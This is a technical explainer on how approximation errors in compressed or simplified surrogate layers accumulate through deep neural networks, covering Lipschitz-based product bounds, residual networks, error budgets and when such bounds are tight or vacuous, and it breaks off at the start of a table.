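# How approximation errors in single layers compound through a deep neural network

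## What a surrogate network is and what a worst-case error bound claims

Each layer of a deep neural network takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and passes a new list to the next. Engineers often replace the layers of a trained network with ones that need less memory or computation, so that the network fits on a small device or runs faster. Researchers make similar replacements when they want a network simple enough to check or understand. A replacement layer rarely reproduces the original's output exactly, and later layers sometimes shrink the small error it leaves and sometimes enlarge it. Error propagation is the study of how much the outputs of the two networks can differ when each replacement layer is nearly accurate by itself.

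### Networks and their layers

Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a survey of how sensitive networks are to changes in their input, define a feed-forward network as a chain of layers, each of which applies a linear map and then a nonlinear activation function. Layer k turns the vector hₖ₋₁ into

hₖ = σ(Wₖ hₖ₋₁ + bₖ),

where Wₖ is a matrix of weights, bₖ is a vector of constants (the bias) and σ is the activation function. Training sets the weights and biases. A common activation function is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without activation functions the matrices would multiply out into a single matrix, and depth would add nothing.

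Many current networks also have residual connections. A residual layer outputs x + φ(x), its input plus an update computed from that input. If the input is off by a small vector e, the output is off by e + φ(x + e) − φ(x). The connection passes e through unchanged, and the resulting change in the update can add to it or partly cancel it.

### Replacing a layer

A surrogate is a simplified network that stands in for a trained one. The surrogates considered here keep the original's sequence of layers but replace each layer with a simpler one. A two-by-two matrix is enough to show the usual ways of simplifying a layer. Suppose a layer has no bias and its weight matrix W has the rows (2.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 2.1).

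A low-rank replacement keeps only the directions that a matrix stretches most. W sends (1, 1) to (3, 3), three times as long, and (1, −1) to (1.2, −1.2), only 1.2 times as long. The rank-one replacement also sends (1, 1) to (3, 3), but it sends (1, −1) to zero. For large matrices, low-rank replacements can save storage. A matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns holds a million numbers, while a rank-50 replacement, stored as two factors, one tall and one wide, holds 100,000. The standard method, truncated singular value decomposition, gives the closest matrix of the chosen rank. *Preserve-Then-Quantize* (2026) uses this property to correct a rounded matrix with a low-rank one.

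Rounding, or quantization, stores numbers with less precision. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) describes it as a switch from floating-point to integer representation for both weights and activations. Pruning removes weights by setting them to zero. *1+1>2* (2025), which combines sparse and low-rank matrices, writes the change to a single weight w as w minus its rounded value for quantization and w minus zero for pruning. Pruning can also delete whole neurons, so that the matrices no longer match in shape. *SimCert* restores the match by filling each gap with a dummy neuron that always outputs zero.

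| Layer | Rows | Output on (1, 1) | Output on (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original W | (2.1, 0.9), (0.9, 2.1) | (3, 3) | (1.2, −1.2) |
| Rank one | (1.5, 1.5), (1.5, 1.5) | (3, 3) | (0, 0) |
| Rounded to whole numbers | (2, 1), (1, 2) | (3, 3) | (1, −1) |
| Pruned below 1 | (2.1, 0), (0, 2.1) | (2.1, 2.1) | (2.1, −2.1) |

The rank-one and rounded layers are exact on (1, 1) but wrong on (1, −1), so testing a replacement layer on only one input can be badly misleading.

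The local error is the difference between the outputs of a layer and its replacement when both receive the same input. The end-to-end error is the difference between the outputs of the original network and the whole surrogate on the same input. *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* (2025), a study of pruned language models, makes the same distinction, using the terms "matrix-local error" and "accumulated error". The two errors differ because, once the surrogate runs by itself, its later layers receive inputs that are already slightly wrong.

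Suppose the original network applies W, then ReLU, then a final layer that multiplies the first coordinate by 4.4 and ignores the other. On the input (1, −1), it computes (1.2, 0) and then 5.28. The surrogate, with both layers' weights rounded to whole numbers, computes (1, 0) and then 4, so the end-to-end error is 1.28. The first layer's local error is 0.2. Given the original network's (1.2, 0), the rounded final layer outputs 4.8, so its local error is 5.28 − 4.8 = 0.48. The remaining 0.8 of the end-to-end error is the first layer's 0.2 multiplied by 4 in the surrogate's final layer.

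### Measuring an error and its growth

An error is a vector, so any statement about its size needs a norm, which is a rule for assigning lengths to vectors. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates. The largest-coordinate norm is the largest absolute value of any coordinate. An error of 0.01 in each of 10,000 coordinates has size 0.01 under the largest-coordinate norm and size 1 under the Euclidean norm.

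The operator norm of a matrix A is the most it can stretch any vector, meaning the largest value of ‖Ax‖/‖x‖ over all nonzero x. With Euclidean length, it equals the largest singular value and is also called the spectral norm. W has operator norm 3, attained at the vector (1, 1). The difference between W and its replacement has operator norm 0.2 for the rounded version, 0.9 for the pruned one and 1.2 for the rank-one version. The local error is at most this norm times the length of the input, and ReLU cannot increase that error.

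The Lipschitz constant extends the idea to nonlinear functions. It is the largest ratio of output change to input change, ‖f(x) − f(y)‖/‖x − y‖, over all pairs of different inputs in the domain. For a matrix on the whole space, it is the operator norm. ReLU has a constant of 1, and Luo and colleagues derive 1/4 for the sigmoid function and about 1.13 for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. They also show that a residual layer's constant is at most 1 plus the constant of its update.

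A function's Lipschitz constant depends on the domain. For example, W followed by ReLU has a constant of 3 over the whole plane. The inputs (1, 1) and (2, 2) map to (3, 3) and (6, 6), which are three times as far apart, and no pair is stretched more, because W stretches distances by at most 3 and ReLU by at most 1. Close to (1, −1), however, the second neuron outputs zero, so on a small domain around that point the constant is only about 2.28, the length of the row (2.1, 0.9). Where both coordinates are negative, the layer outputs only zeros and its constant is 0.

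A worst-case error bound also depends on the norm used to measure the error. The matrix with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) rotates the plane and changes no Euclidean length, so its spectral norm is 1. Under the largest-coordinate norm, a matrix's operator norm is the largest sum of absolute values in any row, which here is 1.4. The matrix reaches this value on the vector (1, −1), which it maps to (1.4, 0.2). A bound that multiplies such norms over many layers will therefore differ greatly between the two, even though the network and its errors are the same. A Euclidean bound also applies to each coordinate, but converting a bound on each of n coordinates into a Euclidean bound multiplies it by √n.

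The choice of norm may depend on what the error bound is used for. A classifier outputs one score per class and picks the highest, so the largest-coordinate norm suits it. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) shows that if no score differs by more than τ between a network and its pruned version, then the correct class's lead over its nearest rival differs by at most 2τ. When the pruned network's lead is more than 2τ, the original must pick the same class.

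### The worst case and the average

For a network f, a surrogate f′ and a domain X, a worst-case bound has the form

‖f(x) − f′(x)‖ ≤ ε for every x in X.

Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, define the error between two networks as the supremum of the left-hand side over X, the smallest number that the difference never exceeds. A bound ε is any number proved to be at least that supremum. The proof needs only the weights of both networks and a description of X, not test data. Testing gives a lower bound, since the largest error in any set of trials cannot exceed the supremum. The worst case therefore lies between the largest measured error and the smallest proved bound. A wide gap between the two may come from weak testing or a loose proof.

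*Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* bounds the local error of a pruned layer by the operator norm of the removed weights times a limit on the size of the activations that can reach the layer from X. For the pruned version of W, with input coordinates between −1 and 1, this gives 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 in the largest-coordinate norm. The input (1, 1) produces exactly that error, so the bound is exact for this one layer. Combining such bounds over many layers without losing exactness is much harder.

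An average error over data is a different kind of claim from a worst-case bound. *Data-Dependent Coresets for Compressing Neural Networks with Applications to Generalization Bounds* (2018) evaluates compressed networks by averaging the difference in outputs over a test set. If 999 of 1,000 test inputs show no difference and one shows a difference of 40, the average is 0.04 and the worst case is at least 40. The average also covers only the tested inputs. Statistical theory can extend it to new data. *Bound to Disagree* (2026), which also uses "surrogate" for a compressed stand-in, gives a bound that holds with probability 0.99 on the gap in expected loss between a network and its quantized version. Expected loss is still an average, so a rare large error barely changes it.

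Li and colleagues think the worst-case requirement is often too strict. A single bad input in X is enough to fail it, so a surrogate that deviates too far on 0.5% of inputs fails just like one that does so on 10%. They ask instead that the difference stay below ε on at least a fraction γ of the domain, measured by volume. This is reasonable when inputs arrive by chance, but volume is a poor guide to which inputs arrive. For example, nearly all of the volume of the space of possible images is static. The weaker requirement also gives less assurance if an adversary picks the input or if the rare case is the one that matters.

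That worry is why researchers who try to explain how networks work are interested in worst-case bounds. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) want a simplified description of a network to come with a limit on how much the discarded detail can change a chosen behaviour, even through improbable and possibly catastrophic perturbations. They expect a probabilistic guarantee to be achievable and treat a strict limit on every discarded component as the ideal.

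### Why the domain must be stated

The error of most surrogates is unbounded over all possible inputs. Rounding W gives an error of (0.2, −0.2) on the input (1, −1) and (20, −20) on the input (100, −100). Error also grows with the input in large models. *SERQ* (2026), a method for quantizing language models, uses the fact that a rounded layer's output error is the input times the weight error, and so focuses on the weights that multiply large activations. A bound of 0.2 on the rounded layer's error is therefore true or false only for a specified range of inputs.

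Bounding the input domain is especially important for some layers, such as self-attention, the operation by which a transformer, the architecture behind language models, mixes information between positions in a text. As Luo and colleagues explain, self-attention has a finite Lipschitz constant only over bounded regions. One of the limits they collect on this constant grows with the square of the input's size and roughly with the square of the text's length. A small domain therefore gives a small error bound, but the bound doesn't hold for inputs outside that domain. A limit on the network's inputs also implies limits on what each hidden layer receives, but someone must compute them, and any slack in them enlarges the final bound.

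### Vacuous bounds

An error bound is vacuous if it is correct but rules out nothing. Suppose the outputs of both networks always lie between −10 and 10, whatever the weights are. The outputs can then never differ by more than 20, so a calculation that certifies an end-to-end error of at most 40 adds no information. The same bound of 40 would be informative for networks whose outputs range over thousands, so judging a bound requires knowing the range of the outputs.

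A bound that isn't vacuous may still be too large for its purpose. Xiang and Shao tried to verify a safety property of 27 networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. They replaced each network, which had six hidden layers of 50 neurons, with one that had two hidden layers of ten. The small networks have fewer layers than the originals, so they are not layer-by-layer surrogates, but the bound has the same form. They then enlarged the region of unsafe outputs by the certified error. If the small network's outputs all fall outside the enlarged region, the original is safe. Each check on a small network took at most 1.3 seconds, while checking an original took up to 504 seconds.

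The method settled 18 cases and left nine open, which Xiang and Shao attribute mainly to certified errors that were too large. According to their table, however, three of the nine original networks were unsafe, so no correct bound, however tight, could have certified them. The other six were safe, with certified errors of at least 0.0369, while every case the method settled had a certified error of 0.0254 or less. For those six, the bound was correct but too large to decide the question, even though the outputs may have been much closer than the bound guaranteed.

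## How layer errors add up and multiply: the product bound

Each replacement layer in a surrogate introduces a local error and enlarges or shrinks the error already in its input. The standard worst-case bound uses two numbers for each layer, a limit on the local error and a Lipschitz constant. It combines them with the triangle inequality, the rule that the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths.

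### The recursion and its closed form

Suppose a network has n layers, and a surrogate replaces each layer fₖ with an approximation f′ₖ. On an input x, the original network computes hₖ = fₖ(hₖ₋₁) and the surrogate computes h′ₖ = f′ₖ(h′ₖ₋₁), with h₀ = h′₀ = x. The accumulated error after layer k is eₖ = ‖h′ₖ − hₖ‖, so e₀ = 0 and eₙ is the end-to-end error.

Subtracting and adding f′ₖ(hₖ₋₁), the replacement layer's output on the original's activation, splits the error in two:

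h′ₖ − hₖ = [f′ₖ(h′ₖ₋₁) − f′ₖ(hₖ₋₁)] + [f′ₖ(hₖ₋₁) − fₖ(hₖ₋₁)].

The left bracket compares the outputs of one layer on two inputs that are eₖ₋₁ apart. Its length is at most Kₖeₖ₋₁, where Kₖ is the Lipschitz constant of f′ₖ. The right bracket is the local error, whose length is dₖ. The triangle inequality then gives

eₖ ≤ Kₖ eₖ₋₁ + dₖ.

For three layers, this works out as

e₁ ≤ d₁,
e₂ ≤ K₂d₁ + d₂,
e₃ ≤ K₃K₂d₁ + K₃d₂ + d₃.

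Continuing to layer n gives the closed form

eₙ ≤ Σₖ dₖ · Kₖ₊₁Kₖ₊₂ ⋯ Kₙ.

Each local error is multiplied by the constants of all later layers, and the results are added. K₁ does not appear because both networks receive the same x. The product Kₖ₊₁ ⋯ Kₙ is the product bound on the Lipschitz constant of the layers after layer k.

Suppose a network has 12 layers, each with a local error of at most 0.01. If each layer can at most double the error it receives, the first layer's error contributes up to 0.01 × 2¹¹ = 20.48 to the output error, the second layer's up to 10.24, and the last layer's up to 0.01. The bound on the total is 40.95, and half of it comes from the first layer. If no layer enlarges the error it receives, the local errors only add, and the bound is 0.12. If every layer at least halves the error it receives, the bound is about 0.02, and half of it comes from the last layer.

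When all layers have the same local error d and the same factor K ≠ 1, the sum equals d(Kⁿ − 1)/(K − 1). If K is below 1, the sum never exceeds d/(1 − K), however deep the network is.

| Factor per layer | 6 layers | 12 layers | 24 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0197 | 0.0200 | 0.0200 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 1.5 | 0.21 | 2.57 | 337 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 40.95 | 167,772 |

If outputs always lie between −10 and 10, they can differ by at most 20, so the bound of 40.95 is vacuous. No better bound can be computed from only the number of layers, the factor by which each layer can amplify errors, and the error each replacement adds. A chain of 12 single neurons that each double their input, with replacements that each add 0.01, has an error of exactly 40.95. This example doesn't show how close trained networks come to the bound.

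### Residual networks

A residual layer, which outputs h + φ(h), has a factor of at most 1 + K, where K is the Lipschitz constant of the update φ. Xu (2026), in *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization*, states the resulting theorem for transformers with rounded weights. If each quantized block's update has Lipschitz constant Kₖ, and its local error on the unquantized network's activations is at most εₖ, then

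eₙ ≤ Σₖ εₖ (1 + Kₖ₊₁) ⋯ (1 + Kₙ).

The proof is the recursion above with 1 + Kₖ in place of Kₖ. With 12 blocks of constant 0.5 and local errors of 0.01, the factor per block is 1.5 and the bound is about 2.6. In a network without residual connections, the same constant gave a bound of 0.02.

The factor is never below 1, because the Lipschitz constant of an update limits its size but not its direction. The updates φ(h) = 0.5h and φ(h) = −0.5h both have constant 0.5, but the first gives a layer that multiplies errors by 1.5 and the second gives one that halves them. A bound based on the constant alone has to hold for both.

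Growth stays moderate if the constants shrink as depth increases. When each of n blocks has a constant of at most 1/n, the product of the factors is at most (1 + 1/n)ⁿ, which is always below 2.72. For twelve blocks of constant 1/12, the bound is about 0.19, compared with 0.12 from adding the local errors.

Xu also uses the theorem to explain why errors in early transformer blocks matter so much in practice. An upper bound alone can't establish this, because it is consistent with later blocks either amplifying or damping an early error. Xu's numerical experiments simulate one layer at a time, so they don't test how errors travel between blocks.

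### Swapping one layer at a time

A different proof of the closed form shows more clearly where each local error arises and which layers amplify it. We start with the surrogate and restore the original layers one at a time, beginning at the input. After k swaps, the mixed network has k original layers followed by n − k replacement layers. Swap k changes only layer k, whose input is hₖ₋₁ both before and after the swap because every earlier layer is already original. The output of layer k therefore changes by the local error on the original's activation, and the surrogate's later layers amplify that change by at most the product of their constants. After n swaps the network is the original, so the end-to-end error is at most the sum of the n resulting changes in the final output.

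The swaps can also go in the opposite order, starting with the original network and replacing layers from the input end. Layer k then receives the surrogate's activation, h′ₖ₋₁. Its local error on that activation passes through the original's later layers, so the bound multiplies the error by those layers' constants. The closed form looks the same, but dₖ is now the local error at h′ₖ₋₁, and Kₖ now refers to the original network.

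The two-layer example in the previous section used the first version, which gave 0.2 × 4 + 0.48 = 1.28. The second version gives the same total. On the surrogate's activation (1, 0), the original's final layer outputs 4.4 and the surrogate's outputs 4, so the final layer's local error is 0.4. The first layer's local error is still 0.2, and the original's final layer multiplies it by 4.4, so the total is 0.2 × 4.4 + 0.4 = 1.28.

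The algebra of a single linear layer explains the agreement. Let δ be the error in the layer's input and ΔW = W′ − W the change in its weights. Then

W′(h + δ) − Wh = Wδ + ΔW h + ΔW δ.

Xu gives the same expansion for a residual layer, where the skip connection adds another δ. The last term, ΔWδ, is a product of two errors. Grouping it with Wδ gives W′δ, the error from earlier layers multiplied by the surrogate's weights. Grouping it with ΔW h gives ΔW(h + δ), the local error measured on the surrogate's activation. Combining local errors measured on the original's activations with constants from the original's layers omits ΔWδ, so the result is no longer a proved bound.

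In one version, engineers can measure each layer's local error separately on the original network's activations, which a single run provides, but they need the surrogate's constants to combine the errors. The other version uses the original's constants, which are available before anyone has built a surrogate.

Maier, Syben and colleagues (2019), in *Learning with Known Operators reduces Maximum Training Error Bounds*, use the original network's Lipschitz constants. They study problems such as computed tomography, where software reconstructs an image from X-ray measurements by weighting them, filtering them, projecting them back across the image and setting negative values to zero. Physics fixes some of these steps exactly. They treat each step as a layer, insert the known steps unchanged and train only the others. Their theorem bounds the error in each output coordinate by the sum, over layers,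 of the local error times the Lipschitz constant of all the true layers that follow. A known layer has no local error, so its term disappears, but its constant still multiplies the errors of the trained layers before it.

This theorem uses the tail constant, which is the Lipschitz constant of all later layers taken as one function. The swapping proof allows this because each change passes through the later layers as a block. The tail constant is at most the product of those layers' separate Lipschitz constants and can be smaller, so other methods may bound it more tightly than the product does.

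### When a local guarantee stops applying

A local guarantee usually covers only a limited set of activations, such as those the original network produces. As errors accumulate, the surrogate's activations may drift outside that set, where the guarantee no longer applies.

Suppose the second layer of a network returns its single input unchanged, f(x) = x, and in the original network that input is always between 0 and 1. A surrogate network replaces this layer with f′(x) = x + 50·max(0, x − 1). Between 0 and 1, the replacement has a local error of 0 and a Lipschitz constant of 1. If the surrogate's first layer outputs 1.01 where the original's outputs 1, a bound based on that local error and Lipschitz constant would limit the final error to 0.01. But the replacement outputs 1.51 where the original second layer outputs 1, so the actual error is 0.51.

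Both versions of the proof fail here. If local errors are measured on the original's activations, the local error of 0 is correct, but the replacement's constant between 1 and 1.01 is 51. If they are measured on the surrogate's activations, the original's constant of 1 is correct, but the local error at 1.01 is 0.5. Using the correct values in either version raises the bound to 0.51.

One fix is to work through the layers in order. If the accumulated error before layer k is at most r, then the local error bound and Lipschitz constant for layer k must hold within distance r of every activation the original network can produce there. This isn't circular, because r depends only on earlier layers. However, a larger r means that both must hold over a larger set, which can raise them and make r larger for the next layer.

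If every layer of the surrogate has a Lipschitz constant that holds everywhere, as a weight matrix followed by ReLU does, it is enough to prove the local guarantees on the original network's activations. Self-attention has no such constant, so transformers need explicit limits on their activations.

*A Deep Risk Estimator for Known Operator Learning* (Maier, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) explicitly assumes that each trained layer maps its domain into the domain of the next layer. A designer can enforce this by clipping every coordinate of a layer's output to its permitted range. If the original network's activations lie within that range, clipping never moves the surrogate's activations further from them and often moves them closer.

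Methods that quantize a language model usually measure local errors on a few hundred sample texts, so they give no guarantee for other inputs. Some of these methods run the samples through the already quantized layers before quantizing the next one. According to Xu, fitting each layer this way compensates for part of the error accumulated so far. Each layer is also fitted to inputs like those it will later receive, at least for texts that resemble the samples.

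### Errors caused by changed weights

When a surrogate changes only the weight matrices and the activation function has a Lipschitz constant of 1, each local error is at most the norm of the weight change times the length of the incoming activation:

dₖ ≤ ‖ΔWₖ‖ · ‖hₖ₋₁‖.

For a network without biases whose activation function maps zero to zero, the activation entering layer k has length at most ‖x‖·‖W₁‖ ⋯ ‖Wₖ₋₁‖. The norms of the layers before layer k therefore limit how large its local error can be, and the norms of the layers after it limit how much that error can grow. Every term of the sum contains a norm for every layer.

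This gives the bound a simple relative form. Let rₖ = ‖ΔWₖ‖/‖Wₖ‖ be the relative change in layer k. The changed matrix has norm at most (1 + rₖ)‖Wₖ‖, so layer k contributes at most

‖x‖ · ‖W₁‖ ⋯ ‖Wₙ‖ · rₖ(1 + rₖ₊₁) ⋯ (1 + rₙ).

The expression rₖ(1 + rₖ₊₁) ⋯ (1 + rₙ) equals the product of the factors from layer k onward minus the product from layer k + 1 onward. When the contributions are added, everything cancels except the first product and the final 1:

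eₙ ≤ ‖x‖ · ‖W₁‖ ⋯ ‖Wₙ‖ · [(1 + r₁)(1 + r₂) ⋯ (1 + rₙ) − 1].

The part before the square bracket is the largest output possible under the norms, and the bracket gives the error as a fraction of that output. If each of 12 layers changes by 1%, the bracket equals 1.01¹² − 1, or about 13%. If each changes by 10%, it equals 214%, well above the 120% that comes from adding the changes.

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, prove a simpler version. Their aim is to limit a classifier's error on new data, and the proof needs to know how far random noise in the weights can move the outputs. For ReLU networks without biases, they assume that no layer's relative change exceeds 1/n. The product of the factors (1 + rₖ) then stays below Euler's number, about 2.72, and for inputs of length at most B they obtain

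eₙ ≤ 2.72 · B · ‖W₁‖ ⋯ ‖Wₙ‖ · (r₁ + r₂ + ⋯ + rₙ).

The proof of the lemma uses induction on depth, with the surrogate's constants and the original's activations. For a 1% change in each of 12 layers, the lemma gives a bound of 33%, while the product form gives 13%. The lemma doesn't cover 10% changes in these layers, because they exceed its limit of one twelfth.

Both results compare the error with the largest output the norms permit, and the actual output for a given x may be far smaller. *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning* (Bernstein, Vahdat and colleagues, 2020) compares the error with the actual output. It begins with a network that multiplies its input x by two numbers, a and b, so the output is abx. Changing a by Δa and b by Δb changes the output by a relative amount of at most (1 + |Δa|/|a|)(1 + |Δb|/|b|) − 1. If both numbers change by 10%, the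 output changes by at most 21%.

For matrices, their theorem has the same product, with the size of each matrix measured by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It also has a factor of (κ²β/α)ⁿ in front, where κ is an upper limit on every matrix's condition number (the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value), and α and β are the least and the most by which the activation function can scale a distance. The factor is needed because the original network's output may lie in a direction that the matrices stretch little, while the error lies in one that they stretch a lot. With κ = 2, α = β and 12 layers, the factor is about 17 million, so for a 1% change in each layer, the theorem guarantees only that the error is at most 2.1 million times the size of the original output.

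The theorem's conditions also exclude many surrogates. ReLU maps all negative inputs to zero, so α is 0 and the theorem doesn't apply. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest modelling ReLU with α = β = ½. The condition on κ also applies to the weight changes, so it rules out any change that sends some direction to zero. Rounding the two-by-two matrix in the previous section produced a change that fails this condition, because it sends (1, 1) to zero.

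Bernstein and colleagues then drop the factor in front and call the result a modelling assumption. They apply it to gradients, the directions that training follows, and test it on networks of 2 and 16 layers trained to read handwritten digits. When they moved all the weights of the 16-layer network along the gradient, its loss and gradient changed roughly exponentially with the relative size of the move. The changes were much milder in the 2-layer network. This supports the product form as a description of how deep networks respond to moves along the gradient. Rounding errors don't follow the gradient, so the result may not apply to them.

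A bound can also use only the sizes of the layers and ignore the trained weights. *Conformalized Quantile Regression and Minimax Limits of Fixed-Score Calibration* (2026) proves one for networks with L hidden layers whose weights and biases lie between −1 and 1 and whose inputs lie between 0 and 1. If no parameter changes by more than Δ, no output changes by more than

Δ · (L + 1) · (p₀ + 1)(p₁ + 1) ⋯ (p_L + 1),

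where p₀ is the number of inputs and p₁ to p_L are the numbers of neurons in the hidden layers. Each factor is the most that a neuron can add up when all its weights, and its bias, are as large as allowed. For 100 inputs and three hidden layers of 100 neurons, the multiplier of Δ is about 416 million. Keeping the output error below 0.01 would then require parameters accurate to about 2 parts in 100 billion. The bound holds for every network of that shape, so it also has to hold for the worst one.

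### Turning the bound into an error budget

Designers often start with the error they can accept at the output and need to know how accurate each layer must be. Let the target be E. Giving each of the n terms in the closed form an equal share E/n yields

dₖ ≤ E / (n · Kₖ₊₁ ⋯ Kₙ).

For a target of 0.12 over 12 layers, each share is 0.01, and the permitted local errors are as follows.

| Factor per layer | Layer 1 | Layer 6 | Layer 12 |
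|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20.48 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1.5 | 0.00012 | 0.00088 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0000049 | 0.00016 | 0.01 |

An early layer's error is multiplied by the factors of all the layers after it, so early layers need the most accuracy when those factors exceed 1, and the last layers need the most when the factors are below 1.

Equal shares are a sensible default for rounding. Each extra bit of precision roughly halves a layer's local error, so if all layers have the same number of weights, equal shares reach the target with the fewest total bits. With a factor of 2 per layer, each layer then needs one more bit of precision than the next, and the first needs 11 more than the last. If some layers have more weights than others, an extra bit of precision adds more to the total there, and the total is smallest when each layer's share is proportional to its number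 of weights.

Late layers lose their advantage when the budget limits relative weight changes. The product (1 + r₁) ⋯ (1 + rₙ) doesn't depend on the order of its factors, so every layer can change by the same relative amount. To keep the error within 10% of the largest possible output for the given norms, each of 12 layers may change by 1.1^(1/12) − 1, or about 0.8%. This agrees with the table because the largest possible activation also doubles from layer to layer when the norms are 2. A 0.8% change in a late layer therefore causes a much larger local error than the same change in an early one, but fewer layers remain to amplify it.

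Burkholz (2022), in *Most Activation Functions Can Win the Lottery Without Excessive Depth*, gives a budget for individual parameters. The paper shows how to prune a large random network until it imitates a given target network, and it needs to know how closely each parameter must match. For an output error of at most ε, summed over all outputs, each weight or bias in layer k may be off by

εₖ = ε / [n · wₖ · Tⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ · (1 + Mₖ₋₁) · (1 + ε/n) · P].

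Here wₖ is the number of neurons in the layer, T is the activation function's Lipschitz constant, and Mₖ₋₁ is the largest possible sum of the absolute values of the incoming activations. P is the product of the norms of the weight matrices between layer k and the output layer, each increased by ε/n to allow for that matrix's own errors. The formula divides the target among layers and then among neurons. The term 1 + Mₖ₋₁ appears because a weight error is multiplied by an incoming activation, while a bias error is added directly.

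In an experiment on handwritten digits, Burkholz allowed an error of 0.01 in every parameter. The ReLU target network had hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons and classified 97.99% of the test images correctly. The pruned imitations scored 97.78% and 97.96%, depending on the construction. For a first layer of 300 ReLU neurons, the formula caps the error at 1/300, about 0.0033, whatever the target ε. The imitations therefore performed well with errors that the lemma doesn't cover, although accuracy is an average and is weak evidence about the worst input.

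Bounds on average errors follow the same pattern. Maier and colleagues (2026) bound the expected squared output error by a sum of expected squared local errors, each multiplied by the squared constants of the later layers and by a power of two. The powers of two come from the inequality (a + b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b², which the proof applies at every layer, and they can dominate the bound. With 12 layers, constants of 1 and expected squared local errors of 0.0001, the theorem gives a bound of 0.61. Applying the triangle inequality to root-mean-square errors gives 0.12, or 0.0144 when squared, so the proof technique alone makes the bound about 43 times larger.

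Their theorem also assumes that each trained layer's error shrinks in a known way as the number of training examples grows. Solving for that number gives the examples needed to reach a target error. The formula contains constants that are rarely known in practice, so Maier and colleagues fit them to small pilot runs, which makes the result a forecast rather than a proved bound.

Extra bits of precision can offset an error factor that grows exponentially with depth, and the number of bits needed grows only in proportion to depth. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Width is Less Important than Depth in ReLU Neural Networks*, build a narrow, deep network that imitates a wide one by processing its layers one at a time and keeping only the leading bits of each number. If the wide network has w neurons per layer and weights of size at most B, each layer's Lipschitz constant is roughly wB at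 most, and n layers can multiply an error by about (wB)ⁿ. Each extra bit offsets one doubling of the error. With 100 neurons per layer and weights up to 1, offsetting a factor of 100 per layer takes about 6.6 bits per layer, or about 80 bits per number over 12 layers. Vardi and colleagues call their estimate of the Lipschitz constant rough and note that a stronger assumption about it would remove the extra dependence on depth.

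Engineers use far fewer bits than that. Xu describes 3 or 4 bits per weight as standard for running large language models, which are usually much deeper than 12 layers. Surrogates rounded that coarsely can work well on test data, but a budget based on such large constants gives them no guarantee for the worst input.

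## When the product bound is exact and when it is far too large

The product bound is exact only if every layer stretches the error it receives by the largest possible factor. Whether that happens depends on the direction of the error, which neurons are active, and the biases, none of which appear in the bound.

### Layers that line up

Every matrix has an input direction that it stretches most, and it sends that direction to some output direction. The product bound becomes exact when each layer's output direction is the one that the next layer stretches most. To build such a network, choose vectors a₀, a₁, …, aₙ of length 1 with positive coordinates and any positive numbers K₁, …, Kₙ, and set

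Wₖ = Kₖ aₖ aₖ₋₁ᵀ.

This matrix sends aₖ₋₁ to Kₖaₖ and every perpendicular direction to zero, so its operator norm is Kₖ. For an input t·a₀ with t > 0, every neuron's value is positive, so ReLU changes nothing. The output is t·K₁K₂⋯Kₙ·aₙ, so the Lipschitz constant is the full product.

The same network attains the bound on the end-to-end error. Suppose each replacement layer has an additional bias of dₖaₖ. Its local error is at most dₖ, and exactly dₖ on the activations that t·a₀ produces. Each error points in the direction that the next layer stretches most, and the errors add without cancelling, so the end-to-end error is exactly Σₖ dₖ · Kₖ₊₁ ⋯ Kₙ. This extends the previous section's chain of doubling neurons to layers of any width and to any list of norms and local errors, so no smaller bound can be derived from the norms and local errors alone.

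Scaman and Virmaux (2018) point out in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* that a network attains the product bound only if its activation functions carry each matrix's leading output direction to the next matrix's leading input direction.

Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, study networks of square matrices with no activation functions. They prove that if the matrices multiply to the identity, whose Lipschitz constant is 1, the product bound equals 1 only when each matrix stretches all directions equally. If one matrix stretches some directions more than others, the remaining matrices have to undo the difference. The product bound leaves out this cancellation, so it is larger than 1.

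### Layers that undo one another

Let A = diag(10, 0.1), which multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and let B = diag(0.1, 10), which does the reverse. Each has norm 10, so the product bound for A followed by B is 100. Together they return every vector unchanged, so the true norm is 1. For six such pairs in a row, the product bound is 10¹² and the true norm is still 1.

The bound on the end-to-end error is also far too large. Suppose these 12 matrices are the layers of a network, with ReLU after each, and every replacement layer shifts its output by a vector of length at most 0.01. Multiplying the layers' separate constants gives an error bound of about 1.1 billion. An error from an A layer can grow tenfold in the B layer that follows, but the later pairs can't increase it further. An error from a B layer passes only through complete pairs and doesn't grow at all. The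 tail constants therefore alternate between 10 and 1, giving a bound of 6 × 0.1 + 6 × 0.01 = 0.66. The error reaches this bound on positive inputs when each replacement layer adds 0.01 to the second coordinate of its output.

Scaman and Virmaux also analyse a less artificial case, in which each matrix stretches one direction much more than all others and these directions are random. A ReLU layer multiplies each coordinate by a slope of 0 or 1. It best aligns one matrix's output direction u with the next matrix's input direction v when it keeps only the coordinates where uᵢvᵢ is positive, or only those where it is negative. In wide layers, the kept products add up to about 1/π in size. Each activation layer between two matrices therefore makes the product bound too large by a factor of about π. The total factor is about 100 for five matrices and 294,000 for 12. If the matrices stretch several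 directions almost equally, misalignment inflates the product bound less.

Scaman and Virmaux also trained ReLU networks with two inputs and 20 neurons per layer. A grid search can closely approximate the true Lipschitz constant of a network with so few inputs.

| Layers | Product bound | Constant found by grid search | Ratio |
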